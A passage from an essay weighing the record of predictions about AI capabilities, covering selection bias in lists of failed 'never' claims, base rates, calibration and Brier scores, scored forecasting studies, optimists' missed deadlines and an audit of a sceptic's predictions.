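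The second claim is largely untested, because people posed all of these problems and solving a problem doesn't always require a new concept. In May, François Charton, who works on mathematical AI at Axiom Math, told Physics World that building theories was "completely out of reach right now". The same month, Gowers guessed that AI would soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. Neither has proposed a test, and mathematicians usually recognize a good concept only after others have found uses for it.

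Much of the answer to the first question probably lies in proofs people have not yet digested, including most of the October results. Aaronson (2026), in the jokingly titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that explaining the Riemann proof will take years because people can only work at "biological speeds". But the shorter Lean version and Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide both appeared within a week of the announcement, so it may take less time.

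## What the record means for forecasts of AI

AI systems have now done many things that critics said they couldn't, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give the next claim that AI can't do something. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, observed that many prominent claims that only people can do certain tasks had quickly proved false. This observation does not give the share of such claims that failed, and the way people collect them makes that share look larger than it is.

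### From a list of failures to a base rate

A base rate is how often predictions of a given type have turned out true. For example, if someone listed 15 claims that machines can't do something, and found that systems had since done 12 of those things, the raw failure rate would be 12 ÷ 15, or 80%.

That list is probably biased. A confident "never" that a computer disproves within a year makes a good story, while hardly anyone retells a cautious claim that held. Suppose people are three times as likely to remember a met claim as any other. Each met claim should then count for a third as much, and the corrected rate is

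(12 ÷ 3) ÷ (12 ÷ 3 + 3) = 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 57%.

Nobody has measured how strong this bias is. If people were ten times as likely to remember claims that were later met as claims that weren't, only 29% of claims would have been met, and the critics on the same list would usually have been right. The only reliable way to avoid this bias is to write claims down before anyone knows how they will turn out.

Reporting only selected forecasts can also make a forecaster look more accurate. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes eleven successful or partly successful forecasts from an annual review of the field. Its publishers also give their full record since 2018, in which 33 forecasts were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, so 48% were fully right.

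Claims that are not yet met are hard to score, because a claim that AI will never do something can be proved wrong at any time but never proved right. If a forecaster leaves out the claims that are still standing, every "never" that remains is a failure. If the forecaster counts them as successes, a claim from last week counts as much as one that has stood for 30 years. The tables of predictions in the earlier sections contain nine met claims, two that held and three not yet met. Leaving out the last three gives a failure rate of 82%, and counting them as successes gives 64%.

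Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they solve it by counting each patient only for the time observed. To use illustrative numbers again, suppose critics made 20 claims at least a year ago and 5 failed in their first year. Of the 15 survivors, 5 are only a year old, so just 10 have been through a second year, and 2 of those failed. The chance that a claim stands for two years is then

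15/20 × 8/10 = 60%.

This method also avoids exaggerating how quickly such claims are overturned. The overturned claims about language models each lasted about three years or less, whereas Dreyfus's prediction about chess lasted 32. Any claim from 2022 that will take 18 years to overturn still stands today, so nobody can yet have seen a slow failure among the recent claims.

A base rate gives a forecaster a starting probability, and calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. A critic who is 95% sure of each of 20 claims should expect one to fail, and eight failures would show serious overconfidence. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the combined forecasts implied, though the forecasts were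 systematically too high or too low in some high-stakes areas.

Saying AI will "never" do something amounts to a forecast of 0%, which scores badly when it is wrong. The usual measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If two of ten such claims turn out wrong, a critic who said 0% every time averages 0.20, while one who said 20% every time averages 0.16.

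### Deadlines that passed

Optimists have a poor record too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took about forty years to come true, and the theorem took about as long, or nearly seventy years if only a famous problem counts. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, quotes a 1970s forecast by Marvin Minsky of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, although Minsky later disputed the quotation. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, but it had none by then.

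Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists one failed prediction from each of 23 well-known people, 22 of whom expected too much too soon. The exception, Dreyfus, set no deadline. The list can't show that optimists are wrong more often than sceptics, because it includes only failed predictions, and people who say "never" have no deadline to miss.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five forecasts as settled by September 2026. One had come true, the forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that had not come true were that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

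Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outdo radiologists within about five years, but in 2025 radiologists were still in short supply and used AI as an aid. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Public estimates from large companies were then around 25–30%, according to Keenable. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's securities filing. Amodei's forecast was wrong about the date and, for most companies, the scope, but it was much closer to the truth than a claim that AI would never write most code.

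In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade. Experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed. This suggests that many forecasters chose a date that felt comfortably far away and had little evidence for it.

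If something doesn't happen within the two years someone predicted, the forecast was wrong about speed, but the event may still happen, whereas a critic who said a machine would never do something is wrong about what is possible once a machine does it, and no later event can change that. On chess, Simon and Newell made the first mistake and Dreyfus made the second. The best forecast in 1965 would have been a wide range of dates that excluded both "two years from now" and "never".

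People can easily say "nobody knows" and still make a prediction. In 2009, Aaronson remarked that human-level AI might take thousands of years. He later wrote that he had considered himself radically uncertain. In practice he had asked only the people who expected dramatic change to prove their case, and so had assumed that things would stay much the same.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a trend will continue. Carlini's example is NASA, whose share of the US budget rose tenfold in its first three years and fourfold in the next four. Someone who extended that curve in the 1960s would have expected a base on the Moon, but the share soon halved, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

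### Forecasts that researchers scored

Researchers can avoid selective memory by collecting probabilities in advance and scoring them later. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict scores on two tests for language models. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% a year later, but it was 50%.

Accounts differ on whose forecasts were least accurate. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the largest errors came from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of AI researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Both report that progress was faster than nearly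 everyone expected.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to what happened at the 2025 olympiad, and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three on language-model tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

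The four failures were not independent, because one unexpectedly good period for AI would raise all four results. The forecasters were not cautious about technology in general, since they expected far more progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

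Surveys of AI researchers show how quickly expert opinion can change. In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that a year later, after ChatGPT came out, the date was 2047. The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. When researchers were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, they gave 2116, although a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

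The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. They put the chance at 20% by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, and 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed.

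The people who expect the fastest progress have also had their forecasts scored. Early in 2025, 421 people, many of them readers of the AI Digest newsletter, predicted how AI would develop that year. Half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their results, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, with some of the others.

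| Who and when | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes | Too slow |
| Specialists, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Yes | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | 320,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | Too fast |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Help with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% | Yes, in 2026 | Too slow |
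| AI Digest group, 2025 | Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest group, 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
| AI Digest group, 2025 | Best score on Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest group, 2025 | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
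| AI Digest group, 2025 | Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, but even with the right one, the growth rates that many of the forecasters assumed would have given at most about $19 billion. So the enthusiasts were roughly right about test results, but they overestimated some outcomes outside the tests and underestimated others.

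*AI 2027* (2025), a more detailed scenario, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon far surpass people. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its authors judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as they had predicted.

Forecasters' timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are still long. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding, since a system must beat nine in ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

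The same survey asked experts to forecast a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

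### An audit of a confident sceptic

Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, has argued for years that AI has stopped improving and that the companies behind it are in trouble. In 2026, the software engineer Dan Luu checked Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. He had ChatGPT list the predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, then read the original posts and removed any prediction that no outcome could disprove.

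The forecasts were poor on both capabilities and business. Zitron said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should have lost his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. In 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

Zitron also argued in 2024 that models would not start hallucinating less, and that this would limit what AI could do. Luu replied that even then a programmer could have a model rewrite its code until the code ran and passed its tests. Zitron had mistaken a weakness of the model for a limit on any system built around it, as several other critics of language models had.

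A critic on Reddit had marked Zitron wrong for predicting OpenAI's collapse, but Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. Luu did not count this prediction because it was almost certain to come true. Luu also noticed that after some dated predictions failed, Zitron decided that dates were not very useful and made more open-ended claims, which nobody can score.

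The audit has weaknesses. An AI model made the first selection, Luu plainly dislikes Zitron's work, and he expects the post to contain errors. But someone who expresses near-certainty should almost never be wrong, so a few clear misses are enough to show overconfidence.

Luu has been equally critical of optimists. In 2022 he reviewed futurists from a Wikipedia list, to avoid choosing them himself, and found most of their predictions wrong. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu puts it at 7% for the same predictions. Both Kurzweil, who kept forecasting enormous progress, and Zitron, who kept forecasting none, found large audiences.

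### Which claims deserve weight

Carlini proposes discounting arguments that are based on how a model works and include no test. Physics explains why no tower can reach the Moon, but there is no comparable law for what language models can't do. Until about 2021, he was fairly certain that training a model to predict the next token would not produce an internal model of the world or more than a few coherent paragraphs. He advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to say now what result would change their mind.

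Bender and Koller, LeCun and Vitor each named a test that systems then passed. Their predictions were wrong, but naming a test let everyone learn from them within a few years. Chollet also reasoned from how models work, and his claim that scaling alone would not solve his puzzles still stands, though it was little help in predicting what systems that used more than scaling could do.

Optimists' forecasts should face the same test. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, drew a line on a graph from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to an automated AI researcher in about 2027. The journalist in the Portside newsletter objected that the scale on the vertical axis was invented, so nobody could say where on it a researcher belonged.

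A second useful question is whether the task has a verifier, a quick and reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Go, software and mathematics all have one. Marcus predicted in 2024 that the new reasoning models would do best in such areas and less well elsewhere. Results in mathematics since then have matched his prediction, and the one success among the AI Forecast Ledger's settled forecasts was a mathematics contest. Knowing that a task has a verifier doesn't tell forecasters when AI will succeed at it, though, as the low scores on the hardest Erdős problems show.

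Forecasters do better if they predict capability and economic effect separately. Hinton's forecast about radiologists combined a claim about reading scans with one about jobs, but a hospital can adopt the software without dismissing anyone. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the use of AI lags far behind its invention, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The 2025 revenue figures are evidence that models are becoming useful faster than that.

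### Tasks without a quick check

The strongest reason for caution is that the record comes mostly from tasks that someone could check. A claim counts as met only if people can agree that a system did the task, so the scoring excludes claims about wisdom, good judgment or important new concepts. An 80% failure rate for claims about chess, sums and puzzles would therefore be weak evidence about the excluded claims.

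Training may widen the difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks, because feedback on open-ended tasks is slower. A go program gets the result of a game within minutes, but a company may wait years to find out whether a strategy was good, and mathematicians may wait decades to see whether a definition was fruitful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. They call AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organizational change than by its capabilities.

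Some predictions of this kind have dates. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, forecast that AI will max out existing benchmarks by about 2028 but will still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. The essay sets out views shared by people who otherwise disagree about the long-term future of AI.

Several of the failed "never" claims were about tasks that have no exact check. No program can confirm that a model has understood a story about spilled juice or a sentence about a stubborn man, and the bet about images needed human judges. Models improved at all of these tasks. Next-token training needs no such check, and a reward model trained on people's preferences can serve as a rough one. The studies of AI research ideas suggest that reward models work worst where people can't tell a good answer from one that only sounds good.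 The lack of an exact check is therefore a reason to expect slower and less even progress, but only a weak reason to expect no progress.

Forecasting is an intermediate case. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting social and political questions, partly because he doubted that they could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge. He withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), citing open mathematics problems that models had since solved. At the time, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a competition on the forecasting site Metaculus.

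Developers can check a model's forecasting without waiting months for world events to settle, by testing it on thousands of questions that were settled after its training data ended. Nobody has a comparable set of new concepts whose worth became clear only after a model's training ended.
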